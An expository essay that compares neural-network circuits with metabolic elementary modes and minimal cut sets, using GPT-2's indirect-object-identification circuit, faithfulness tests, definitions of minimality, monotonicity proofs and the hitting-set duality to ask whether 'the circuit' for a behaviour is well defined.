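# Minimal sufficient subnetworks and minimal cut sets: is "the circuit" for a behaviour well defined?

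## Circuits in neural networks and pathways in cells

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of this work consists of finding circuits. A circuit is a subnetwork, usually small, that researchers propose as the part of a model that produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The usual evidence is an experiment in which they switch off the rest of the model and the behaviour remains.

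In the reverse experiment, researchers switch off the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. The behaviour may survive, because the model has another route to the same answer. The circuit is then sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. It is not obvious what "the circuit for" the behaviour means in such a case, or what one would have to remove to stop it.

Biologists who study metabolism met this problem earlier. A cell can often make a substance by several chains of reactions, so blocking one chain leaves the others open. To deal with this, the biologists defined elementary modes and minimal cut sets. An elementary mode is a working pathway that fails if any part is removed. A minimal cut set is a set of deletions that stops a function, where every deletion in the set is needed. Neither idea depends much on chemistry, so both may help with neural networks.

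### A model as a graph of components

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it through two kinds of unit. Attention heads move information between token positions, while an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of ordinary artificial neurons, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a running sum:

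state after layer k = input + everything the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to k have added

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) turn this sum into a graph. Whenever a unit f takes a + b as its input, they draw an edge from a to f and another from b to f. Since the residual stream contains every earlier output, each head receives an edge from every unit in the layers before it. Each MLP receives those edges plus edges from the heads in its own layer, and the final output receives an edge from everything.

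GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model and the standard test case, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Each head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what it passes along. With those inputs counted separately, the rule gives GPT-2 small a graph with 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output.

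Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. The units they keep or remove may be whole heads, single neurons or edges, and "component" here means whichever unit they have chosen.

### What ablation does

Researchers ablate, or remove, a component of a running model by replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs) with something uninformative. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on a different input.

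Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a notation for testing circuits. G is the whole graph, C is a circuit inside it, and C̄ is the rest of the graph. f_C(x | C̄ = α) is the model's output on input x when the components in C compute as usual and those in C̄ are fixed at the replacement values α. Φ(C, G) is a true-or-false condition on such outputs. It might require that the circuit's output probabilities stay within a set distance of the full model's.

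A faithfulness test determines whether a subnetwork passes, given fixed inputs, a metric, a threshold and a type of ablation. A set of components is a sufficient subnetwork if it passes when everything else is ablated. It is a minimal sufficient subnetwork if, in addition, no proper subset of it passes.

The choice of replacement values matters. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset, so setting that output to zero can do damage unrelated to the behaviour under study. Using the average instead avoids this but leaves information in place. According to Chen and colleagues, circuits found with substituted activations typically fail when everything outside them is set to zero, because the substitutes still carry much of the original information. They use the term "sheaf" for a subnetwork that still works under this stricter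 test.

### One example: indirect object identification

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has since become one of the field's most common tests. A simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

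The metric was the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and the difference here is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sent along a chosen path with what it would have sent on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped sharply, that path carried something the task needed. The first step found three "Name Mover Heads" in the late layers, which copy the right name to the output. The next found four heads that steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name, and later steps found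 heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit had 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

Later methods automate the search. Barez and colleagues describe ACDC, a 2023 algorithm that works backwards from the output, patching each edge and deleting it if the metric changes by less than a threshold. Another method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once, which is much faster but approximate.

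When the 26 heads in the IOI circuit ran normally and average values replaced the outputs of all the other heads, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. The MLPs were left untouched throughout. A smaller version, without the backup and negative heads described below and with fewer of the heads that detect repetition, came within 0.1, so it would be the better circuit if keeping the behaviour were the only criterion.

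Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads together, expecting to break the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started copying the name. They picked out the eight with the strongest effect and called them Backup Name Mover Heads, since they take up this job only when the main heads are gone. They guess that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards tolerance to missing parts, but this remains a hypothesis.

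Redundancy in this task goes beyond backups. Chen and colleagues later found two subnetworks that each solve IOI perfectly but share only 4.1% of their combined edges.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy model that contains two identical chains of components with no parts in common. The model's output is correct if either chain works, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Stopping the behaviour requires breaking both. Since the chains are identical, there is no reason to call one of them "the" circuit. Real models are messier, but Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at the same time, and they name redundant pathways as one reason.

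### Metabolic networks

A cell's metabolism consists of chemical reactions that turn substances, called metabolites, into other metabolites. Most reactions need an enzyme, a protein that speeds them up. The cell makes each enzyme from a gene, so biologists can usually remove a reaction by deleting a gene (a knockout).

The standard description of such a network is the stoichiometric matrix N. It has a row for each metabolite and a column for each reaction, and each entry says how many units of the metabolite one run of the reaction makes (positive) or uses up (negative). Here is the matrix for a small branched network of the kind with which Schuster and Hilgetag (1994), in *On Elementary Flux Modes in Biochemical Reaction Systems at Steady State*, illustrate their theory:

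| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

R1 brings X into the cell. From there X can leave directly through R2, or R3 can turn it into Y, R4 can turn Y into Z, and R5 can export Z.

Let r be the list of reaction rates, one number per reaction. Biologists call such a list a flux vector, or simply a flow. At steady state the amount of each internal metabolite stays constant, because the network makes it exactly as fast as it uses it. In matrix form:

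Nr = 0

In the small network, inflow must equal outflow, which gives three equations: r1 = r2 + r3, r3 = r4 and r4 = r5. Some reactions are also irreversible, meaning that they run in only one direction under the conditions of the cell, so their rates cannot be negative (r_i ≥ 0).

The support of a flow is the set of reactions active in it, supp(r) = {i : r_i ≠ 0}. It omits the reactions' speeds and lists only which parts are in use, as a circuit diagram does for a neural network.

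### Elementary modes

If all five reactions are irreversible, the small network has two basic ways of running. One is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), in which X comes in and goes straight out. The other is (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), the longer route through Y and Z. Every other steady flow is a mixture of the two. For example, (5, 2, 3, 3, 3) is twice the first plus three times the second.

These two flows are the network's elementary modes. Klamt, Zanghellini and von Kamp (2025), in *Minimal cut sets in metabolic networks*, define an elementary mode as a non-zero flow e that satisfies Nr = 0 and the direction constraints, where no other such flow has a support that is a proper subset of supp(e). If any reaction in an elementary mode is removed, the remaining reactions can no longer sustain a steady flow. Flows that differ only by a positive factor count as the same mode, since they are the same pathway running at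 different speeds.

Schuster and Hilgetag introduced the concept because the existing mathematics described pathways badly. The flows that satisfy Nr = 0 form a vector space, so every flow is a combination of vectors from a small set called a basis. But a basis is not unique, may include flows that run an irreversible reaction backwards, and may have fewer members than the cell has meaningful routes. Schuster and Hilgetag wanted the simplest flows that made biochemical sense, with separate functions in separate vectors.

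To count as "simplest", a mode must not break down into simpler flows, but it may be longer than another mode. If "simplest" meant having the fewest active reactions, only the two-reaction route in the small network would qualify, and the description would omit the route through Y and Z. Similarly, a minimal sufficient subnetwork need not be the smallest one.

The definition yields a unique set of modes for any network. In a simplified scheme of how cells break down and rebuild glucose, Schuster and Hilgetag found nine modes. One is glycolysis, the textbook pathway for breaking glucose down. Two build glucose from different starting materials, and three are futile cycles, in which reactions reverse one another. None of the nine is the pathway of the network, and biologists do not expect one to be.

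The list also includes modes that are possible but that the cell may not be using at a given moment. Which modes operate depends on how strongly the cell activates or inhibits each enzyme, and the matrix does not include that information.

### Minimal cut sets

Steffen Klamt and E. D. Gilles introduced minimal cut sets for metabolism in 2004. According to Clark and Verwoerd's *Minimal Cut Sets and the Use of Failure Modes in Metabolic Networks* (2012), they wanted to know how a network can fail, which of its parts are crucial, and which reactions to target to suppress an unwanted function. Reliability engineers already had a similar concept for industrial systems, where a cut set is a combination of part failures that makes the whole system fail.

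Cut sets are defined for a target reaction t, the one to stop. A set of reactions C is a cut set if removing them leaves only steady flows with no flow through t (r_t = 0). It is a minimal cut set if no proper subset of C is also a cut set.

In the small network with R5 as the target, only one mode uses R5, so any of R1, R3, R4 or R5 is a minimal cut set by itself. When pathways are redundant, a minimal cut set can contain more than one reaction. Klamt and colleagues give an example with four elementary modes, two of which lead to the unwanted product. It has eight minimal cut sets. Two of them contain one reaction each, the export of the product and the uptake of the raw material, and the other six are pairs. One pair is R5 and R10, and deleting only one of those two leaves an alternative pathway to the product. This is the chemical counterpart of the IOI result, except that here the second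 deletion can be worked out in advance, because the modes are known and each cut set has to contain at least one reaction from every mode that uses the target.

A cut set can stop a metabolic network from making its product without disconnecting the network's diagram. In an example from Clark and Verwoerd, two reactions on the way to the product each need the compound C alongside another ingredient. Deleting reaction R3 removes the supply of C and stops production, although an ordinary graph would still show a path from the raw materials to the product. The same can happen in neural networks. The Name Mover Heads need a signal from other heads to pick out the right name, so a path from "Mary" to the output can remain intact while the model loses the ability to choose between the names.

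### How the two correspond, and where they part

The definitions line up as follows.

| Metabolic network | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reaction | Component (head, MLP, neuron or edge) |
| Knockout | Ablation |
| Target reaction | Target behaviour |
| Possible steady flow through the target reaction | Subnetwork that passes the faithfulness test |
| Elementary mode that uses the target reaction | Minimal sufficient subnetwork |
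| Minimal cut set | Minimal set of components whose ablation stops the behaviour |
| Nr = 0 and the direction constraints | No counterpart |

This correspondence is an analogy between definitions, not a published theorem. In the nearest published result, Hadad and colleagues prove a duality between circuits and small "blocking" subgraphs of a neural network.

The main difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that metabolism obeys a linear conservation law and a neural network does not. Linear algebra on the matrix N can determine whether any given set of reactions can carry a steady flow, without an experiment. A language model has no such equation. Its residual stream is a sum, but each term is a nonlinear function of the terms before it. For example, when Wang and colleagues patched the signal from the four heads that steer the Name Movers, the Name Movers began to attend more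 to the wrong name. To find out whether a subnetwork works, one has to run it or analyse it with a verification program, and the answer holds for the chosen inputs, metric, threshold and ablation.

Without the conservation law, some guarantees no longer hold. Restoring a reaction to a cell never makes a steady flow impossible, because the flow can leave that reaction unused. Restoring a component to a model, however, can make it perform worse. For example, GPT-2 small contains two "Negative Name Mover Heads" that lower the model's score for the correct name, so a subnetwork that passes the test without them might fail with them. Knockouts also have a clear physical meaning in cells, where the reaction's rate becomes zero, but researchers who ablate a head must choose what it outputs instead.

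For redundancy, the most important loss is the ability to list dormant routes. A pathway that a cell is not using still appears in its list of elementary modes, because the list comes from the matrix rather than from observing the cell. Interpretability researchers have no such matrix, and a search for components that affect the output on ordinary inputs can miss a backup that is idle on those inputs. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they had ablated the main ones.

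## Defining sufficient and minimal

Researchers judge whether part of a neural network is sufficient for a behaviour with a faithfulness test, which they have to design themselves because neural networks have no equivalent of a metabolic network's stoichiometric matrix. Two groups using different tests can therefore study the same behaviour in the same model and disagree about whether a subnetwork is sufficient, without either having made a mistake.

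A sufficiency test requires five choices: the inputs, the metric, the threshold, the values that replace removed activations, and the kind of component to keep or remove. Together, these choices determine which subnetworks pass the test and are therefore sufficient, and which of those are minimal. A different test can give different sufficient subnetworks, so a phrase like "the minimal circuit for IOI" has no meaning until someone has made all five choices.

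### How much the choices matter

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of methods. They also retested the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues. With averages as the replacement values, the circuit originally scored 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, and in the version closest to the original hypothesis about the circuit, the median was well over 100%. Replacing the averages with values from other sentences lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning that the ablated model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

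With a threshold of 90%, for example, the same circuit would be insufficient under the original test but sufficient under the edge-based one.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then computed the percentage. Miller and colleagues found that computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives substantially higher scores. A few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is close to zero for them.

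The metric and the threshold also affect how large a circuit has to be. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in a three-layer, 34-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. When they required the circuit's score for the right digit to stay within 2 points of the full network's, the circuits averaged 12.6 neurons. Tightening the tolerance to 0.5 points raised the average to 19.7, and loosening it to 3 lowered it to 9.4. Under a different metric, where the right digit only had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 5.2 neurons were enough. When all ten digit scores had to stay within 4 points, the circuits needed 25.6 neurons, three quarters of the network.

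The circuit a search finds can depend on the inputs, even when the task stays fixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often each occurs in the training data, added a mixed control group, and ran ACDC three times per group on five Pythia models. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure from band to band, and those for rare tokens were larger. But circuits found on one band mostly worked on the others, and in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different edges. A difference between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model computes the answer in two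 different ways.

The same study shows that whether a circuit looks sufficient can depend on whether the test keeps individual edges or whole heads and MLPs. ACDC selects individual edges, but many researchers evaluate the result by keeping every outgoing edge of any head or MLP that has at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser test can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the selected edges. A circuit that looks sufficient under the looser test may therefore get most of its accuracy from edges that ACDC discarded.

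Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights come from a short program, so its mechanism is known. Even so, it has two correct circuits, one for each of two types of ablation. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One attention head uses the position of each token, which it receives along an edge from the input. Position information is the same in every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero destroys the position information, so the edge has to stay.

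This had already made an earlier evaluation of ACDC and two other search methods misleading. The evaluation compared their output with the zero-ablation circuit, although all three methods ablate by substituting values from other inputs, so they appeared to miss part of the circuit. All three perfectly recover the circuit that matches their own ablation.

The circuit found also varies with the search settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports results for an instruction-tuned Llama model on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. Changing both how the search combines edge scores across inputs and which replacement values it uses reduced the circuit's overlap with the study's median circuit to 0.086, where 1 means identical edges and 0 means no shared edges.

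One response is to score components instead of sorting them into "in" and "out". Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines a "soft circuit", which assigns each edge the average change in the metric when that edge alone is ablated. This removes the threshold but does not help with redundancy. In a model with two identical chains, ablating any single edge changes nothing, so every edge in both chains scores zero. Finding out which sets of components are sufficient therefore requires testing sets rather than single edges.

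### Circuits that must work alone

The choice of replacement values has divided researchers more than the other four. Most studies use patched activations, meaning averages or values from a different input. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) argues that patching removes too little. The study measured the cosine similarity between the signal on each edge of GPT-2 small during a normal IOI sentence and the signal that patching would put in its place. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. It was 0.943 for averages, 0.996 for values from an altered version of the sentence, and 0.597 for values from a completely different sentence. Under the first two kinds of patching, a removed edge therefore still sends a vector in nearly the same direction as before.

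I think a defender of patching would answer that this is the purpose of the method.

The altered sentence differs from the original only in its names, so the signals should be nearly identical, and the small difference between them may be the part that identifies the right name. High similarity shows that patching preserves a lot of information, but that may not include the information the task depends on.

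A sheaf is a subnetwork that is sufficient under zero ablation, the stricter test. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term for sets of edges and weights in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, while Chen and colleagues use it for sets of edges alone.

The two standards give very different results. ACDC used patching to find an IOI circuit with 2.45% of the edges in GPT-2 small. When Yu and colleagues set the rest of the model to zero, this circuit chose the right name in 51.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing between the two names. Their method, DiscoGP, uses gradient descent to learn an on-off switch for every edge and every weight. It found a sheaf with 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights that chose the right name every time.

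The comparison is somewhat unfair to ACDC, which chose its edges under one test and was then evaluated under another, but it does show that a circuit and a sheaf for the same task are different objects. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing between them according to the question. To complete an IOI sentence, a model has to determine that a name should come next, and then which name. Zero ablation removes both kinds of information, so the subnetwork has to include the components that compute both. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name should come next, so the subnetwork only has to select the right one.

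### Four meanings of "minimal"

Even for a fixed test Φ, "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four and illustrate them with a network small enough to check by hand.

The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of the values it combines are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. Since v6 is always 0, the output is x2. A subnetwork passes if, with the removed components set to 0, it also outputs x2 for all four possible inputs.

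Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 pass. Including v6 makes no difference, so these are eight subsets of v1 to v5, each with or without v6. Four of the eight keep v1, together with both or neither of v2 and v3, and both or neither of v4 and v5. The other four leave out v1 and keep exactly one of v2 and v3 and exactly one of v4 and v5, since x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2.

The four definitions narrow down the 16 sets as follows:

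| Type of minimality | Condition on a passing set C | Sets that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component makes C fail | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component makes C fail | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No proper subset of C passes | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing set anywhere has fewer components | 1 |

Quasi-minimality is a very weak condition. Even the full network satisfies it, because removing v1 makes the output 0, although the network also contains v6, which does nothing. Local minimality rules out every set containing v6 and leaves the eight sets without it.

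A locally minimal set can still be much larger than necessary. In {v1, v2, v3}, removing v1 changes the output to x1 ⊕ x1 = 0, and removing either v2 or v3 changes it to x1 ⊕ x2, so removing any one component breaks the circuit. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves {v1}, which passes. v2 and v3 only cancel each other, yet a researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that both are necessary. The same is true of {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, which Hadad and colleagues give as an example of a set that is only quasi-minimal. Removing any one of its components breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.

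The network's minimal sufficient subnetworks are the five subset-minimal sets {v1}, {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}, which correspond to elementary modes. Only {v1} is cardinally minimal. Someone looking for the smallest circuit would find {v1} and might call it "the circuit", although the other four compute the same function without v1.

Checking subset-minimality directly takes a lot of work, because any subset of the circuit could in principle pass the test. A circuit with 26 heads, like the one for IOI, has about 67 million subsets. Whether there is a shortcut depends on a property of the test.

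### Monotone tests

A test is monotone if adding components to a subnetwork that passes never makes it fail. In symbols, if C ⊆ C′ and Φ(C, G) is true, then Φ(C′, G) is true.

Metabolic knockouts are monotone, since a flow can always leave a restored reaction unused. To put this in symbols, let K be the set of reactions that the cell still has. The possible steady flows are

F(K) = {r : Nr = 0, r_i ≥ 0 for irreversible reactions, r_i = 0 for reactions outside K}

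Each deletion adds a condition r_i = 0. Added conditions can only rule out flows, so if K ⊆ K′, then F(K) ⊆ F(K′).

This has three consequences, and most of the theory of cut sets relies on them. The first is that local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent. Suppose that C is locally minimal but some smaller set C′ inside it passes. Pick a component i in C but not in C′. Then C without i still contains C′, so it passes, which contradicts the assumption that removing any one component breaks C. For a circuit with 26 components, 26 single-removal tests would then be enough to establish subset-minimality, without testing all 67 million subsets.

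Monotonicity also means that the list of minimal sufficient subnetworks fully describes the test, because a set passes exactly when it contains one of them. Once a cut has stopped the behaviour, further deletions cannot bring it back.

The XOR network has none of these properties. Only eight of the 32 subsets that contain v1 pass, so the fact that {v1} is sufficient is little guide to whether a larger set containing v1 is too. A cut can also stop working when more components are deleted. Deleting v1 from the full network stops the behaviour because the remaining components cancel to 0, but deleting v2 and v4 as well restores it, because v3 and v5 can then produce x2 without interference.

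XOR may look like an artificial choice, but ordinary neurons can behave the same way. Hadad and colleagues give an example with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Three hidden units compute

v1 = ReLU(x), v2 = ReLU(x), v3 = x

and the output is v1 − v2 + v3. For x between 0 and 1, the first two cancel and the output is x. Removing v1 gives 0, removing v2 gives 2x, and removing v3 gives 0, so no single unit can go. Removing v1 and v2 together leaves the output at x. Adding more cancelling pairs extends the example to networks of any size.

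In this network, v2 suppresses what v1 contributes, as the Negative Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 small. Adding such a component can make a circuit fail a test that sets a minimum score. If the test instead requires the circuit to match the full model closely, leaving the suppressor out can make the circuit fail because it does the task too well. The scores above 100% for the IOI circuit would fail a strict test of this kind.

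### Searching by removal

The simplest way to find a minimal circuit is a greedy search:

1. Start with the whole model.
2. Go through the components in a fixed order, and test the current subnetwork without each one in turn.
3. If it passes, delete the component for good. If it fails, keep the component.

Many circuit-discovery methods have roughly this structure. The search takes n tests for a model with n components. Hadad and colleagues prove that the result is subset-minimal if the test is monotone. Suppose a smaller set C′ inside the final circuit also passed, and let i be a component of the circuit that is not in C′. The search kept i because the subnetwork at that step failed without it. But even without i, that subnetwork contained all of C′, so a monotone test would have passed it.

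Without monotonicity, one pass guarantees much less. Repeating the pass until nothing more can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the computation grows with n². On the XOR network, the search removes v6 and stops at {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, whatever the order, because no other single component can be removed. The resulting circuit is five times as large as the smallest sufficient one.

A binary search is much faster but guarantees only quasi-minimality. It deletes large blocks of components at once and halves the search range after every test. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, it would need about 15 tests. A single greedy pass would need 32,491, and repeated passes could need over 500 million in the worst case. In experiments on the MNIST network, the binary search finished first but left larger circuits than the greedy search.

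Even where the guarantee holds, the greedy search finds only one minimal sufficient subnetwork. In a model with two identical chains, it breaks whichever chain it reaches first and returns the other, with no indication that a second chain existed. Reversing the search order can change which chain it returns.

### When a test is monotone

Much depends on monotonicity, and Hadad and colleagues prove that one family of tests always has it. These tests use continuous regions of inputs instead of a handful of samples, and they have two requirements.

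The circuit has to be robust to changes in the input: it must stay close to the full model on every input in a region Z, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. It also has to be robust to the choice of patch: it must stay close whatever values the removed components take, as long as inputs from a region Z′ can produce those values. Together, the requirements are

‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z and every α that inputs in Z′ can produce

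where δ is the tolerance. The test is monotone if Z lies inside Z′ and the activations are "closed under concatenation". This second condition means that if one input in Z′ gives certain values to some components, and another input gives certain values to others, then some input in Z′ produces both sets of values at once.

The proof works because adding a component to the circuit restricts the values that component can take. While it was outside, it could take any value that Z′ allows, and the circuit had to work for all of them. Once inside, it computes its own value, which the two conditions ensure is one of those already allowed. The larger circuit can therefore produce only outputs that the smaller one could also produce, so its largest error cannot be greater.

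Closure under concatenation is a strong condition, and it fails in the case that matters most for redundancy, when two neurons are exact copies whose shared value varies with the input. No input gives the two neurons different values, so the activations are not closed. The condition is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, so a test on such a network may still be monotone, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

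One could avoid this problem by letting each removed component vary independently over a range wide enough to contain every value it might compute. The same argument would then apply, although no published result covers this version. The test would also be stricter, because the circuit would have to preserve the behaviour under combinations of values that never occur in the real network.

### Certified circuits in practice

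Sampling cannot confirm that a circuit works on every point of a continuous region, so Hadad and colleagues use a verification program. To check robustness to the input, they join the full network and the circuit into one network that takes a single input and gives both outputs. The program then proves that the outputs differ by no more than δ anywhere in the region, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

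They compared two versions of the greedy search on four image networks. One version tested each removal on a batch of sample images, usually three from the same class. The other deleted a component only if the verifier could certify the result for the whole region around those images. Both set removed components to zero. Afterwards, the verifier checked how often the circuits from the sampling version held over the region:

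| Dataset | Components in network | Sampled circuits: average size | Sampled circuits that held | Certified circuits: average size | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
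| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the certified circuits held, as their construction guarantees. On MNIST, they had only about three more neurons than the sampled circuits, which held in 19.2% of cases. The sampled circuits contained mostly the right neurons but left out a few that matter only on inputs slightly different from the samples.

This result depends heavily on the size of the region. For MNIST, the region in the table contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.01. With a limit of 0.005, 46% of the sampled circuits held. With a limit of 0.05, none did, and the certified minimal circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons.

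A second experiment varied the patches instead of the inputs. When removed neurons could take any value from a small region around the image, 58.0% of the MNIST circuits found with zero ablation held, as did 55.7% of those found with averages. The certified circuits were smaller this time, averaging 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation.

This is less surprising given that the patches came from images almost identical to the one under test. A "removed" neuron kept nearly its normal value, so the circuit had less to make up for. When the region for the patches grew from 0.005 to 0.05, the certified circuits grew from 11.3 neurons to 23.2. In the experiment that combined both requirements, as the monotonicity theorem does, the search once returned an empty circuit, which counted as sufficient because the patches alone kept the output within the tolerance.

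The tests with the best mathematical guarantees are therefore lenient in the way that worries researchers who study sheaves. They also apply to a much narrower kind of behaviour, since a certified circuit accounts for a network's output near a few images, while the IOI circuit is supposed to account for a whole class of sentences.

Computing time is the other obstacle. Certification took about 2,000 times as long as sampling on MNIST, or roughly 18 seconds per neuron. At that rate, a greedy pass over the edges of GPT-2 small would take almost a week, and each query would be far harder because verification programs still handle transformers poorly. For language models, researchers have to rely on sampled inputs and on tests that nobody has shown to be monotone, so a circuit may contain a smaller sufficient one even if removing any single component breaks it.

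## Converting sufficient subnetworks into cut sets and back

A greedy search finds one minimal sufficient subnetwork, but ablating it may leave others that still produce the behaviour. If the faithfulness test is monotone, a researcher with the complete list of minimal sufficient subnetworks could, without running more experiments, work out which ablations stop the behaviour. Likewise, a complete list of minimal cut sets determines all the minimal sufficient subnetworks. Mathematicians call this relationship a duality.

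### A model with five components

Suppose a behaviour takes two steps. Either a or b can do the first step, either c or d can do the second, and e can do both. A subnetwork passes the test if it completes both steps. No component interferes with another, so the test is monotone.

The minimal sufficient subnetworks are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {e}. A researcher looking for the most compact explanation would report {e}, the smallest circuit. But ablating e does not change the behaviour, because the other four components can still complete both steps.

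Ablating any other single component changes nothing either, nor does ablating any of the ten pairs. Only two of the ten sets of three stop the behaviour when ablated. Ablating {a, b, e} leaves nothing to do the first step, and ablating {c, d, e} leaves nothing to do the second. These two sets are the minimal cut sets, and every larger cut set contains at least one of them.

### Why each list determines the other

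A set hits another set if they share at least one element, and misses it otherwise. Under a monotone test, a set B is a cut set exactly when it hits every minimal sufficient subnetwork. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose that B misses a minimal sufficient subnetwork S. Ablating B leaves all of S in place. Since S passes the test, so does the larger set that remains, and B is not a cut set.
- Suppose that B is not a cut set. The components that remain after ablating B pass the test. Among their subsets that also pass, take one with the fewest components. It is a minimal sufficient subnetwork, and B misses it.

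The minimal cut sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient subnetworks.

In the other direction, a set C is sufficient exactly when it hits every minimal cut set:

- Suppose that C misses a cut set B. Then C is part of what remains after ablating B. That remainder fails, so under a monotone test C fails too.
- Suppose that C fails. Then ablating everything outside C stops the behaviour, so the components outside C form a cut set. This cut set contains a minimal one, which C misses.

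Taking one element from each cut set, {a, b, e} and {c, d, e}, recovers the sufficient subnetworks in the example. Element e is in both cut sets, so {e} is one subnetwork. The other four combine a or b with c or d: {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}.

The same relationship appears in logic. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona (2016), in *The minimal hitting set generation problem*, describe it as two ways of writing one formula. For the example, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

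(a ∧ c) ∨ (a ∧ d) ∨ (b ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ d) ∨ e = (a ∨ b ∨ e) ∧ (c ∨ d ∨ e)

The left side lists the ways to produce the behaviour. Each bracket on the right is a condition that every working subnetwork must meet, and the only way to make a bracket false is to ablate everything in it.

### From metabolism to neural networks

Klamt and Gilles used half of this duality in 2004. Their algorithm started from a network's elementary modes and searched for sets of reactions that included at least one reaction from every mode that uses the target reaction. According to Klamt and colleagues, the pair did not yet know that these were minimal hitting sets, which mathematicians had already studied.

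Klamt (2006), in *Generalized concept of minimal cut sets in biochemical networks*, extended the definition from blocking a chosen reaction to repressing a chosen function, and also recognised that the conversion runs both ways. Haus, Klamt and Stephen (2008), in *Computing Knock Out Strategies in Metabolic Networks*, connected the conversion to the theory of hypergraphs, which are collections of sets drawn from a shared list of elements, and adopted a much faster algorithm from that field.

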